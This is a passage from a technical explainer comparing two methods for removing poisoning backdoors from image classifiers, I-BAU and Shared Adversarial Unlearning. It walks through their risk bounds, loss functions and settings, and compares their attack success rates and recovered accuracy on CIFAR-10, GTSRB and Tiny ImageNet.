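- If the trigger works on the image in the poisoned model, R_sub counts the image when some perturbation in S produces a shared adversarial example.
- If the trigger fails on the image in the poisoned model, R_sub counts the image when any perturbation in S misleads the model under repair.

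They then prove that

R_bd ≤ R_sub ≤ R_adv

Both inequalities can be checked image by image. Suppose the trigger works on an image in the model under repair. If it also worked in the poisoned model, the triggered image is a shared adversarial example, and by assumption S contains the change that produces it. If it failed in the poisoned model, the triggered image is still an adversarial example for the model under repair. R_sub counts the image in both cases, so the left inequality holds. The right inequality holds because every shared adversarial example is an adversarial example.

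For example, suppose the trigger works on 95 of 100 images in a poisoned model. After some repair, it works on only 3 images, 20 of the original 95 have a shared adversarial example, and 4 of the other 5 have an adversarial example, shared or not. If 90 of the 100 images have an adversarial example in total, then R_bd is 3%, R_sub is 24% (20 + 4 out of 100) and R_adv is 90%.

R_sub and R_adv are equal before the first weight update, because the model under repair is still identical to the poisoned model and so every adversarial example is shared. R_sub becomes smaller than R_adv only as the two models' predictions diverge.

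The inequality limits the ASR but not the recovered accuracy (R-ACC), because a triggered image that the model reassigns to another wrong class no longer adds to R_bd. All three risks are computed from the defender's own clean images, so the inequality doesn't cover new images.

Wei and colleagues show that the same inequality holds when an image may carry any of several triggers, each with its own target, if R_bd counts an image when at least one trigger works. If the defender can estimate the target class, counting only shared examples of that class gives a tighter bound than R_sub. For a single universal perturbation, as in I-BAU, they prove a similar chain of inequalities, but only when the attacker adds the same change to every image. Without that condition, R_bd can exceed the universal risk. For example, if each of two images has its own trigger and neither trigger works on the other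 image, R_bd is 100%, while the worst universal perturbation may mislead the model on only one of them.

### Two approximations

The defender can't compute R_sub either, because it depends on which images the trigger works on and on the target class. Wei and colleagues replace it in two steps.

They first treat the trigger as if it worked on every image in the poisoned model. Call the resulting risk R₁, the share of images outside class t that have a shared adversarial example. R₁ differs from R_sub only on images where the trigger failed in the poisoned model, and those make up a share of 1 − ASR, where ASR is the poisoned model's attack success rate. So

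R_sub − R₁ ≤ 1 − ASR

With BadNets on CIFAR-10, the poisoned model's ASR was 95.03%, so the gap is at most about 5 percentage points. Wei and colleagues say the gap is usually negligible, but it may not be for some of their other models. With BadNets on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, the ASR before repair was only 59.25%, so the gap could be as large as nearly 41 points.

Under the assumption about S, R_bd never exceeds R_sub. Replacing R_sub with R₁ loses this guarantee, because R₁ is never larger than R_sub and can be smaller than R_bd. This can happen only if the repair makes the trigger work on images where it failed before. Fine-tuning on correctly labelled clean images seems unlikely to do that often, which may be why SAU also worked on the GTSRB model.

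The other step brings the target class back in. The defender doesn't know which images to leave out, so the risk that SAU actually tries to reduce, R_share, is the share of all clean images with a shared adversarial example. If a fraction f of the clean set belongs to the target class, R_share is at least (1 − f)R₁. Combining the steps gives

R_bd ≤ R_share/(1 − f) + (1 − ASR)

On CIFAR-10, f is about 0.1. If a repair brought R_share down to 2% and the poisoned model's ASR was 95%, the backdoor risk on the clean set would be at most 2.2% + 5%, or 7.2%. This bound holds under the assumption about S, but it requires the true value of R_share. A search that misses some shared examples underestimates R_share, so the defender can't use its result as a guarantee.

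### The inner loss

R_share is a count of images, so it doesn't change smoothly with the pixels or the weights, and gradient methods can't optimize it directly. Wei and colleagues instead use two smooth losses, one for the search and another for the weight update.

For each image, the search maximises

0.01 × ½[CE(h) + CE(h_bd)] − JS(h, h_bd)

CE is the cross-entropy on the correct label, computed for the perturbed image. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the two models' predicted probabilities differ. To compute it, one averages the two sets of probabilities, takes the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each set from the average, and averages the two results. It is zero if the predictions are identical and ln 2, or about 0.69, if they don't overlap.

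For the cat image, three possible perturbations would score as follows. The percentages are made up, and the other classes get no probability.

| Poisoned model | Model under repair | Average CE | JS | Inner loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane 90%, cat 10% | Plane 90%, cat 10% | 2.30 | 0 | 0.023 |
| Plane 90%, cat 10% | Dog 90%, cat 10% | 2.30 | 0.62 | −0.60 |
| Cat 90%, plane 10% | Cat 90%, plane 10% | 0.105 | 0 | 0.001 |

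The shared adversarial example in the top row scores highest. The perturbation that misleads the two models in different ways scores far below the one that misleads neither. So when the search can't find a shared example, it should tend to return an image that both models classify correctly, and such an image won't affect the weight update.

The search uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so the small weight of 0.01 on the cross-entropy doesn't shorten the steps. That weight matters only at pixels where the gradients of the two parts of the loss have opposite signs. Before the first update to the model's weights, the two parts can't conflict because the models are identical and the divergence is zero for every perturbation, so SAU's search is the same as in ordinary adversarial training.

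The model under repair starts as a copy of the poisoned one, so the two also share ordinary weaknesses, and a shared adversarial example may exploit one of these instead of the backdoor. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, argue that a useful perturbed image should mislead the poisoned model, but a clean model should still classify it correctly. The defender has no clean model, so they use the model under repair in its place and favour images that it classifies correctly, whereas SAU looks for images that mislead it.

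### The outer loss

After the search, let k be the class that the poisoned model assigns to the perturbed image, and let p be the probability that the model under repair gives to k. If k is wrong, the loss on the perturbed image is

−ln(1 − p)

If k is the correct class, the loss is zero. Otherwise, the loss is −ln 0.1 = 2.30 when the model under repair still agrees with the poisoned one and p = 0.9, and it drops to −ln 0.9 = 0.105 once p has fallen to 0.1.

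The defender uses the true label only to check whether the poisoned model is wrong, and the probability of the true class doesn't appear in the loss. Suppose the model under repair now gives the perturbed cat a probability of 0.1 for "plane", 0.8 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat". SAU's loss is 0.105, so the update has little to correct. Ordinary adversarial training would use the cross-entropy on "cat", which is 2.30, and keep pushing the model towards "cat".

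This leaves open which class the model will assign to a triggered image once it stops predicting the target class. The gradient of the loss partly answers this. Suppose the model under repair gives a triggered image of a cat probabilities of 0.90 for the target class "plane", 0.08 for "cat" and 0.02 for "dog". A gradient step on the class scores, the numbers that the network converts into probabilities, lowers the score for "plane" by 0.90 times the step size. It raises the other scores in proportion to their current probabilities, by 0.72 times the step size for "cat" and 0.18 times for "dog", so the runner-up gains most. If the cat is still recognisable under the perturbation, the runner-up is probably "cat" and the prediction tends to return to the true class. If the perturbation hides the cat, the model may well predict another wrong class.

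The pressure to lower the score for "plane" also fades as p falls, and at p = 0.1 it is only a ninth of what it was at p = 0.9. The model under repair therefore only has to stop giving the poisoned model's answer. This is easier than learning to recognise a cat through every large perturbation, and it should interfere less with how the model handles ordinary images.

To preserve clean accuracy, Wei and colleagues add the cross-entropy on the unmodified clean images, with the same weight as the loss on the perturbed ones. This is the only part of SAU's outer loss that directly rewards correct answers. The documentation of the released code, BackdoorBench's *defense.sau*, also lists a term for ordinary adversarial training, which would reward correct answers on perturbed images, but its weight is zero by default. The documentation prints most of the descriptions one line below the parameters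 they belong to, so it is safer to check the code before changing the weights.

### The algorithm and its settings

SAU starts with two copies of the poisoned model and changes only one of them. For each small batch of clean images, it does the following:

1. Choose a starting perturbation δ for each image.
2. Compute the gradient of the inner loss with respect to δ, using both models.
3. Move every pixel value by the step size η in the direction of its gradient, δ ← δ + η sign(gradient), then bring δ back into the perturbation set if it has left it.
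4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search has taken five steps.
5. Hold δ fixed and take one gradient step on the outer loss to update the weights of the model under repair.

Wei and colleagues ran SAU for 100 epochs (full passes through the clean set) on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and for 20 on Tiny ImageNet. They say SAU needs far fewer to take effect.

The L∞ bound on the perturbation lets each pixel value change by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adversarial training for ordinary robustness commonly uses 8/255, or about 0.03. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image changes by 0.2, the L2 norm of the change is 11.1, close to I-BAU's bound of 10. The step size is also 0.2, which Wei and colleagues chose to speed up the search. A perturbation that starts from zero reaches the bound in one step wherever the gradient isn't zero. Each later step either leaves a pixel value's change as it is or moves it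 by 0.2, so the only changes the search tries are −0.2, 0 and 0.2. This makes the search coarse, but it can try widely different perturbations in five steps.

SAU doesn't seem to depend much on these choices. Wei and colleagues repeated the repair on CIFAR-10 with a step size of 0.1, with a bound of 0.1, with an L2 bound of 5 and with an L1 bound of 300, where the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the changes. Averaged over seven attacks, the ASR after repair stayed between 2.40% and 2.71% in all five settings, and clean accuracy stayed between 89.53% and 90.41%. R-ACC varied a little more, from 75.66% to 79.69%.

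Mixing clean and heavily perturbed images can make batch normalisation's estimates of the mean and variance misleading, and a small clean set makes this worse. Wei and colleagues therefore hold these statistics fixed during the repair. They do the same for I-BAU and ordinary adversarial training in their comparisons, so this change doesn't explain SAU's advantage over those methods.

SAU's two loops use different losses, so the indirect term need not vanish even after a perfect search. SAU can still leave out the hypergradient because its search moves pixels by fixed amounts according to the signs of their gradients. If a small change in the weights flips none of those signs, the search returns exactly the same δ. The response Jacobian of the search is therefore zero for almost all weights, and the direct gradient is the correct gradient of the loss that SAU computes. When a sign does flip,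 δ jumps, and no gradient captures the jump.

So SAU doesn't need I-BAU's correction, but this doesn't prove that SAU converges. Wei and colleagues' propositions compare risks for a fixed set of weights and don't describe how the weights change during the repair.

"Shared Adversarial Unlearning" reports an experiment that ran SAU for ten epochs on CIFAR-10 models poisoned with BadNets, the low-frequency trigger or the sample-specific attack SSBA, and measured the shared and ordinary adversarial risks on test images. The shared risk fell along with the ASR, while the ordinary risk stayed high. This supports SAU's main idea, because the models lost their backdoors while remaining vulnerable to large perturbations in general.

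### Which part does the work?

SAU changes both the inner search and the outer loss of ordinary adversarial training. To separate the effects of these changes, Wei and colleagues tested each search with each outer loss on poisoned Tiny ImageNet models, using PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18. They repaired the models for 20 epochs and repeated every experiment five times. Before repair, clean accuracy was about 56% and the ASR was close to 100%. Each entry gives clean accuracy, then ASR, in per cent.

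| Search | Outer loss | BadNets | Blended | Low-frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | SAU | 50.60 / 0.27 | 51.47 / 1.02 | 51.31 / 0.72 |
| Shared | Ordinary | 37.21 / 0.30 | 38.35 / 1.77 | 36.68 / 0.17 |
| Ordinary | SAU | 53.05 / 28.57 | 53.16 / 69.22 | 52.57 / 68.65 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 46.66 / 2.48 | 46.39 / 38.03 | 46.69 / 13.68 |

Searching for shared examples lowers the ASR with either outer loss. The effect is largest against the Blended trigger, where the ASR falls from 69.22% to 1.02% with SAU's outer loss and from 38.03% to 1.77% with the ordinary loss.

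SAU's outer loss protects clean accuracy. With shared examples, the repaired BadNets model has an accuracy of 50.60% with SAU's loss and 37.21% with the ordinary loss, while the ASR is almost the same. The accuracy difference is about 13 points for Blended and nearly 15 for the low-frequency trigger. Combining shared examples with the ordinary loss gives the lowest accuracy in the table, so training the model to classify all the shared examples correctly evidently lowers its clean accuracy substantially.

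Combined with the ordinary search, however, SAU's outer loss removes less of the backdoor than ordinary adversarial training does. This is probably because the ordinary search looks only for images that mislead the model under repair. The poisoned model may classify such an image correctly, which makes SAU's loss zero, or assign it to a different wrong class, to which the model under repair already gives a low probability. Most of the perturbed images then contribute little, and the repair is close to plain fine-tuning on clean data. This would also explain why this combination has the highest clean accuracy.

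The comparison of outer losses may overstate the benefit of −ln(1 − p). Ordinary adversarial training usually uses only perturbed images, whereas SAU's outer loss also includes the clean originals, so part of the 13-point difference could come from those clean images. Training with the ordinary loss on perturbed images and the same clean-image term would isolate the effect of −ln(1 − p).

All three triggers in this test are also fixed patterns. The test therefore shows that shared examples help against the kind of attack I-BAU was designed for, but it doesn't isolate their effect against triggers that vary from image to image.

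## How well do the two methods remove different kinds of backdoor?

In Zeng and colleagues' tests, I-BAU brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 20% for every trigger. When Wei and colleagues ran it on larger networks, it had almost no effect on some backdoors. In their tests, SAU usually cut the ASR to a few per cent, but the repaired models often gave triggered images a different wrong label.

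### How the two teams tested

| | Zeng and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | A small VGG network with six convolutional layers | PreAct-ResNet18 and VGG19 |
| Datasets | CIFAR-10, GTSRB | CIFAR-10, GTSRB, Tiny ImageNet |
| Poisoned share of the training set | 20% | 10% |
| Clean images for the repair | 5,000 | 5% of the training set: 2,500 on CIFAR-10, about 1,960 on GTSRB |
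| Measures | Clean accuracy (ACC), ASR | ACC, ASR, recovered accuracy (R-ACC) |

VGG networks are plain stacks of convolutional layers, and VGG19 has 19 layers with weights. Each team tested its own method against rivals. Wei and colleagues, the four researchers who developed SAU, ran I-BAU from the BackdoorBench library with the library's recommended settings. Three of the four researchers also helped to write the library. Their preprint and the published NeurIPS version give the same main results for I-BAU.

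### What Zeng and colleagues counted as success

On CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues stopped each I-BAU repair when the model's ACC had fallen to about the level of the most effective competing defense. Against the BadNets square, that defense was TABOR, with an ACC of 83.78% and an ASR of 8.12%. I-BAU had an ACC of 83.35% and an ASR of 12.30%. More rounds might have lowered I-BAU's ASR further, with some loss of accuracy.

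Under the 20% limit on attack success rate (ASR), TABOR fails against the Blended trigger with an ASR of 21.26%, while I-BAU passes against the smooth trigger with 18.30%. These results differ by less than 3 percentage points, and an attacker whose trigger works on 18% of images can try several images.

These choices matter less on GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset, where the 5,000 extra images raised ACC in every test of I-BAU. The repair could therefore run for 100 rounds without a trade-off.

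### Fixed patterns

In their main tests, Zeng and colleagues use seven fixed triggers. Three are the BadNets square, the Blended cartoon and the smooth pattern. Two are "invisible" triggers, one with a limited L0 norm (the number of values it changes) and one with a limited L2 norm. The attacker optimises the other two, the Trojan square and the Trojan watermark. The last row of the table uses the BadNets square in an all-to-all attack. Each entry gives ACC, then ASR, in per cent.

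| Trigger | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after I-BAU | GTSRB, before | GTSRB, after I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 84.94 / 98.28 | 83.35 / 12.30 | 97.69 / 99.18 | 99.38 / 3.32 |
| Blended | 84.82 / 99.78 | 82.30 / 12.96 | 97.44 / 99.91 | 98.89 / 5.01 |
| Invisible, L0 | 85.36 / 100 | 84.08 / 9.54 | 97.72 / 100 | 99.24 / 0.42 |
| Invisible, L2 | 85.26 / 100 | 83.48 / 7.48 | 97.57 / 99.91 | 97.75 / 0.45 |
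| Smooth | 85.34 / 99.24 | 83.46 / 18.30 | 97.87 / 99.89 | 98.96 / 0.22 |
| Trojan square | 84.76 / 99.66 | 83.18 / 9.82 | 98.12 / 99.98 | 99.04 / 5.11 |
| Trojan watermark | 84.92 / 99.96 | 83.58 / 3.42 | 97.84 / 100 | 99.44 / 2.55 |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 86.38 / 85.02 | 80.34 / 10.46 | 97.10 / 95.42 | 99.13 / 0.04 |

In six of the eight CIFAR-10 tests, at least one other defense had a lower ASR than I-BAU, sometimes with much worse ACC. But I-BAU was more consistent than the other defenses, each of which either left an ASR above 20% or lost more than 10 points of ACC in at least three tests. Fine-pruning, for example, reduced the smooth trigger's ASR to 9.44%, lower than I-BAU did, but left an ASR of at least 66% in the other seven tests.

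Some competing defenses also depend on settings chosen for one dataset. Neural attention distillation worked against several triggers on CIFAR-10, but its ACC on GTSRB fell as low as 10.06%. Its standard training flips images at random, which is harmless for photographs of cats but changes the meaning of a traffic sign.

Wei and colleagues tested both methods on PreAct-ResNet18. In the next table, the first four triggers are fixed and the last three vary from image to image. Each entry gives ACC, ASR and R-ACC after repair. Before repair, every ASR was between 89% and 100%.

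| Trigger | CIFAR-10, I-BAU | CIFAR-10, SAU | Tiny ImageNet, I-BAU | Tiny ImageNet, SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 89.15 / 1.21 / 88.88 | 89.31 / 1.53 / 88.81 | 52.67 / 98.31 / 1.59 | 51.52 / 0.53 / 51.15 |
| Blended | 88.66 / 13.99 / 53.23 | 90.96 / 6.14 / 64.89 | 52.73 / 92.96 / 4.15 | 50.30 / 0.06 / 25.27 |
| Low-frequency | 89.09 / 21.83 / 64.37 | 90.32 / 4.18 / 81.54 | 52.77 / 88.04 / 6.82 | 52.65 / 0.97 / 35.87 |
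| SIG | 85.85 / 1.28 / 55.19 | 88.56 / 1.67 / 57.96 | – | – |
| Input-aware | 90.29 / 63.36 / 32.70 | 91.59 / 1.27 / 88.54 | 50.63 / 56.12 / 24.86 | 54.11 / 0.33 / 42.29 |
| SSBA | 88.15 / 2.17 / 77.28 | 90.84 / 1.79 / 85.83 | 52.52 / 74.77 / 14.31 | 51.85 / 0.11 / 36.36 |
| WaNet | 90.91 / 3.37 / 89.10 | 91.26 / 1.02 / 90.28 | 54.40 / 94.86 / 3.92 | 54.65 / 85.75 / 10.35 |
| Average | 88.87 / 15.32 / 65.82 | 90.41 / 2.51 / 79.69 | 52.62 / 84.18 / 9.28 | 52.51 / 14.62 / 33.55 |

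On CIFAR-10, both methods remove the BadNets backdoor almost completely. The attack success rate (ASR) is near 1%, and the models classify images with the trigger square almost as accurately as images without it.

For the other fixed triggers on CIFAR-10, the two teams got similar results with I-BAU despite using different networks. After I-BAU, the Blended trigger had an ASR of 12.96% in one team's tests and 13.99% in the other's, and the low-frequency trigger had 18.30% and 21.83%. Both patterns cover the whole image, and I-BAU evidently weakens them without removing them. SAU reduced the ASR to 6.14% for Blended and 4.18% for the low-frequency trigger, with better clean accuracy than I-BAU in both cases.

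R-ACC may make the SIG results look worse than they are. No defence that Wei and colleagues tried got R-ACC above 64.20% for this trigger, a faint wave that the attacker adds only to images of the target class. A repaired model has been trained on hardly any images of other classes with the wave, so it may misclassify them just because they are unfamiliar.

On Tiny ImageNet, I-BAU failed against every attack, including BadNets, where the ASR fell only from 100% to 98.31%. The repair still lowered clean accuracy by about 3.6 points. Fine-pruning did about the same, with an ACC of 51.73% and an ASR of 99.99%, so I-BAU may have achieved little here beyond ordinary fine-tuning. The task is also harder for the defender because Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so a 5% clean set contains about 25 images per class, compared with 250 on CIFAR-10. But SAU used the same clean images and reduced the ASR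 below 1% for five of the six attacks.

### Triggers that vary from image to image

Against the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10, I-BAU left an ASR of 63.36% and SAU only 1.27%. This result seems to confirm Wei and colleagues' objection to I-BAU's single perturbation, but it is unusual. The next table gives the average ASR after repair for fixed triggers (BadNets, Blended, low-frequency and, on CIFAR-10, SIG) and for varying triggers (input-aware, SSBA and WaNet), calculated from Wei and colleagues' individual results.

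| Dataset, network, poisoned share | I-BAU, fixed | I-BAU, varying | SAU, fixed | SAU, varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18, 10% | 9.6 | 23.0 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18, 5% | 19.7 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19, 10% | 63.9 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| GTSRB, PreAct-ResNet18, 10% | 34.6 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| GTSRB, VGG19, 10% | 0.5 | 6.3 | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet, PreAct-ResNet18, 10% | 93.1 | 75.3 | 0.5 | 28.7 |
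| Tiny ImageNet, PreAct-ResNet18, 5% | 93.1 | 73.7 | 16.2 | 27.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG19, 10% | 95.3 | 81.7 | 5.2 | 3.3 |

In six of the eight settings, I-BAU did worse against fixed triggers, the kind its objective describes, so its use of a single perturbation can't be the main reason it fails. Even its result against the input-aware attack varies with the setting. The ASR after I-BAU was 7.63% with 5% of the training data poisoned instead of 10%, and 1.94% on GTSRB. Zeng and colleagues also report success against this attack and WaNet in separate case studies.

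This may be partly because some varying triggers create backdoors that are easy to remove. Fine-pruning removes some neurons and trains on clean images, without searching for a perturbation. On PreAct-ResNet18 and CIFAR-10, it reduced the ASR to 0.04% for the input-aware attack and 1.09% for WaNet, but left it at about 99% for the Blended and low-frequency triggers. If fine-pruning is enough to remove WaNet's backdoor, I-BAU's success against WaNet is weak evidence that its search helps. SSBA provides better evidence, because fine-pruning left an ASR of 83.50% and I-BAU left 2.17%.

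SAU's worst result is also against a varying trigger, WaNet. On Tiny ImageNet with PreAct-ResNet18, WaNet still worked on 85.75% of images after the repair, and on 81.75% when the attacker had poisoned 5% of the data. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the warp being larger than SAU's search allows. Size can't be the whole reason, because SAU reduced WaNet's ASR to 2.52% on the same dataset with VGG19. SAU's other clear failure was against a fixed trigger, the low-frequency pattern on Tiny ImageNet, where it reduced the ASR to 0.97% at a poisoning rate of 10% but only to 44.27% at 5%.

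### Several triggers, several targets

In Zeng and colleagues' all-to-all test on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse left an ASR of 82.88%, and TABOR found no trigger. I-BAU reduced the ASR to 10.46%, but ACC fell by six points.

Wei and colleagues got better all-to-all results from I-BAU than its inventors did. Against the BadNets square on PreAct-ResNet18, I-BAU reduced ASR to 1.29%, with an ACC of 89.39%. Across seven all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10, ASR averaged 84.54% before repair, 4.82% after I-BAU and 1.56% after SAU. R-ACC averaged 80.52% after I-BAU and 86.81% after SAU, higher than in the single-target tests.

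The high R-ACC makes sense because a model with an all-to-all backdoor must still identify the true class to produce the attacker's label, while a model with a single-target backdoor can produce it from the trigger alone. The repair therefore has more correct behaviour to build on after an all-to-all attack. With the Blended trigger, SAU's R-ACC was 82.08% in the all-to-all version and 64.89% in the single-target version, so the cartoon hides less of the image than one might infer from the lower figure.

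Zeng and colleagues built their seven-trigger model by training on seven poisoned copies of the training set together. The table shows the four strongest defences on either dataset, with ACC followed by the average ASR over the seven triggers.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.96 / 98.37 | 97.18 / 99.37 |
| I-BAU | 77.44 / 12.96 | 99.09 / 4.18 |
| Neural attention distillation | 77.38 / 10.93 | 10.83 / 11.59 |
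| DeepInspect | 83.74 / 30.37 | 99.33 / 7.21 |
| Fine-pruning | 83.42 / 73.18 | 99.36 / 9.38 |

On CIFAR-10, I-BAU took more than 200 rounds and lost 8.5 points of accuracy, and neural attention distillation had a slightly lower average attack success rate. Zeng and colleagues again stopped I-BAU at the point where its accuracy matched that of its best rival. I-BAU's effectiveness also varied by trigger, which an attacker could exploit. After I-BAU, the L2 trigger worked on 6.92% of images, but the BadNets square worked on 18.64% and the Blended trigger on 18.24%. On GTSRB, where the seven target classes are a small minority of the 43, several defences coped with the attack.

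Wei and colleagues tested SAU on CIFAR-10 models that each had a BadNets backdoor and a second backdoor from one of the six other attacks. SAU reduced the average ASR to 0.57% for BadNets and 2.40% for the second trigger, while ACC dropped from 88.56% to 87.95%. They didn't run I-BAU in this test.

SAU was also tested against an attacker who expects it and trains the poisoned model to resist adversarial perturbations, which should make shared adversarial examples harder to find. Over three attacks on CIFAR-10, SAU still reduced the average ASR from 96.52% to 2.44% without lowering average ACC. However, the attacker trained only against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, while SAU searches up to 0.2, more than six times as far. This training also left the poisoned models with an average ACC of 77.75%, which a buyer might notice.

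### When the trigger fails but the answer is still wrong

On VGG19, SAU does far better than I-BAU on ASR but only somewhat better on R-ACC. Averaged over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the ASR was 3.92% after SAU and 44.48% after I-BAU, while R-ACC was 49.73% and 43.75%. Wei and colleagues' results for individual attacks show why. Each entry gives ASR, then R-ACC.

| Trigger | I-BAU | SAU | Neural Cleanse |
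|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 25.72 / 63.24 | 0.08 / 32.77 | 1.00 / 88.01 |
| Blended | 59.86 / 32.31 | 1.32 / 23.74 | 1.79 / 74.13 |
| Low-frequency | 79.10 / 18.04 | 6.43 / 72.51 | 9.99 / 72.79 |
| SIG | 90.89 / 5.27 | 0.11 / 10.82 | 99.80 / 0.12 |
| Input-aware | 26.22 / 42.51 | 12.49 / 46.19 | 94.58 / 4.79 |
| SSBA | 3.74 / 76.98 | 1.66 / 78.70 | 91.86 / 7.29 |
| WaNet | 25.83 / 67.87 | 5.32 / 83.37 | 88.89 / 10.30 |

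After SAU, the BadNets square almost never produced the attacker's label, but the model classified only 32.77% of the marked images correctly and put the rest in various wrong classes. After I-BAU, the square produced the attacker's label more often, so the backdoor was stronger by the usual measure, but the model classified nearly twice as many marked images correctly.

The model that Neural Cleanse repaired classified 88.01% of the images with the square correctly, so the images are still recognisable and the low R-ACC comes from SAU's repair. This is consistent with SAU's outer loss, which only requires the repaired model to predict a different class from the poisoned one.

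The problem appears on GTSRB as well as CIFAR-10. With PreAct-ResNet18, SAU had a lower average ASR than Neural Cleanse (0.71% against 1.61%), but its R-ACC was also lower (63.33% against 86.10%). For the low-frequency trigger, SAU's R-ACC was 16.89%. With VGG19, I-BAU's average ASR was close to SAU's (3.42% against 2.53%), but its R-ACC was much higher (58.21% against 39.85%).

The defence effectiveness rating (DER) leaves out R-ACC, so it can rate two repairs almost equally even when their R-ACC differs. For BadNets on CIFAR-10 with VGG19, DER is 96.60% for SAU and 96.72% for Neural Cleanse. Neural Cleanse also does nothing when it detects no trigger, and it left four of the seven backdoors in the VGG19 table essentially unchanged.

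### Why the results for I-BAU disagree

The reported results conflict most for the Blended trigger on GTSRB. Zeng and colleagues report an ASR of 5.01% after I-BAU, while Wei and colleagues report 86.45% with PreAct-ResNet18. The tests differed in network, settings, poisoning rate and number of clean images, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most.

I-BAU's effectiveness clearly depends on the network, but neither architecture is always easier to repair, so results on one network are a poor guide to results on another. On CIFAR-10, moving from PreAct-ResNet18 to VGG19 raised I-BAU's average ASR from 15.32% to 44.48%. On GTSRB, the same change lowered it from 17.85% to 3.42%, and the Blended trigger's ASR fell from 86.45% to 0.79%.

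Differences in settings probably explain much of the rest. Zeng and colleagues ran 100 rounds on GTSRB and chose a separate stopping point for each attack on CIFAR-10, while BackdoorBench lists a default of only 10 rounds. According to the preprint by Wei and colleagues, though not the published version, the library's I-BAU updates the weights with a learning rate of 0.0001, a thousandth of the rate in the main I-BAU experiments. That choice is defensible, since Zeng and colleagues used the same rate to repair a PreAct-ResNet18 poisoned with WaNet, but a smaller learning rate needs more updates to have the same effect.

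SAU used that learning rate too, but for at least 20 passes through the clean set. If I-BAU ran for only its default 10 rounds, some of SAU's lead may come from longer training. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same number of weight updates and tune each using only clean accuracy.

Some of the differences may also be due to chance. The main tables of both papers give one figure for each attack, with no spread across repeated runs. I-BAU's ASR against the input-aware attack was 63.36% at one poisoning rate and 7.63% at half that rate, and the higher figure could easily come from an unlucky run. SAU seems steadier. When Wei and colleagues ran it five times on Tiny ImageNet to study its components, the average ASR for BadNets, Blended and the low-frequency trigger stayed within one percentage point of the main results.

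### Does more poisoning make the backdoor harder to remove?

Results from Zeng and colleagues suggest that lighter poisoning is harder for I-BAU, although they describe their 20% poisoning rate as a severe case for the defender. They repeated the Trojan watermark test on CIFAR-10 with a smaller share of the data poisoned. Each entry gives ACC, then ASR, after repair.

| Poisoned share | I-BAU | Neural Cleanse | Neural attention distillation |
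|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83.58 / 3.42 | 81.76 / 6.02 | 56.84 / 0.82 |
| 5% | 84.76 / 9.78 | 83.14 / 5.58 | 79.74 / 6.34 |
| 0.5% | 83.22 / 13.08 | 84.16 / 12.90 | 80.92 / 28.60 |

As the poisoned share fell, the attack success rate (ASR) after I-BAU rose from 3.42% to 13.08%. At 0.5% poisoning, Neural Cleanse did slightly better than I-BAU on both measures. Before repair, the trigger worked on more than 98% of images at every poisoning rate, so poisoning less barely weakened the attack.

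Tests by Wei and colleagues show the same tendency for I-BAU against some fixed patterns. When they halved the poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 from 10% to 5%, the ASR after I-BAU rose from 13.99% to 35.89% for the Blended trigger and from 21.83% to 34.61% for the low-frequency one. The average over all seven attacks still fell slightly, from 15.32% to 13.50%, but only because of a large drop for the input-aware attack. I-BAU may remove the Blended and low-frequency triggers better at the higher rate because a model with more poisoned examples learns to respond to a wider range of similar patterns, which gives the search more chances to find one.

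On CIFAR-10, SAU depends less on the poisoning rate. For BadNets, Blended and the low-frequency trigger, ASR after SAU stayed between 1.17% and 11.58% as the poisoned share rose from 10% to 50%. With half the data poisoned by BadNets, SAU raised ACC from 83.61% to 86.93%, presumably because the clean images corrected some of the damage from the false labels.

At the other extreme, with 0.5% of the data poisoned and a ResNet-18 network, SAU brought the ASR of three attacks below 5%. But the BadNets model's ACC fell from 93.73% to 82.63%, a much larger loss than in the main tests.

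Heavy poisoning defeats a defence that has to train on the poisoned data. When Wei and colleagues tested Gao and colleagues' combined adversarial training against BadNets, it reduced the ASR to 2.50% at a poisoning rate of 1%, but left it at 92.49% at a rate of 10%. The ACC was 75.52% and 74.42% respectively. I-BAU and SAU avoid this problem by training only on images the defender trusts.

### How long the repair takes

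Zeng and colleagues measured the average time each defence needed to bring the attack success rate of a single-target attack below 20%. I-BAU took 6.82 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 7.84 seconds on GTSRB, usually in a single round. The next fastest method took 45.33 and 79.14 seconds, so I-BAU was about 7 times faster on CIFAR-10 and 10 times faster on GTSRB, although Zeng and colleagues claim more than 13 times in their abstract. Neural Cleanse took 385 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 1,865 on GTSRB because it searches for a trigger in each class separately.

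Wei and colleagues set a stricter target, an ASR below 5% with an ACC above 85% on CIFAR-10 or 45% on Tiny ImageNet. Averaged over attacks, I-BAU took 47.00 seconds on CIFAR-10 and SAU took 43.86. On Tiny ImageNet, they took 621.33 and 262.60 seconds. When a method never reached the target, Wei and colleagues entered its maximum running time, so I-BAU's average on Tiny ImageNet mostly reflects that limit. Both teams used the ASR to decide when to stop timing. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the ASR, and so has to run the repair for longer or risk stopping too soon.

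## What happens when the trigger lies outside the set being searched?

I-BAU and SAU each search only a set of perturbations of a chosen kind and size. I-BAU limits the L2 norm of a single perturbation shared across images, while SAU limits how much each pixel value may change. Each method's theory covers a trigger only if the trigger belongs to that method's set. In experiments, both methods have removed some backdoors whose triggers lie outside their sets, and SAU has failed to remove some whose triggers lie inside its set or probably do.

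### How large should I-BAU's bound be?

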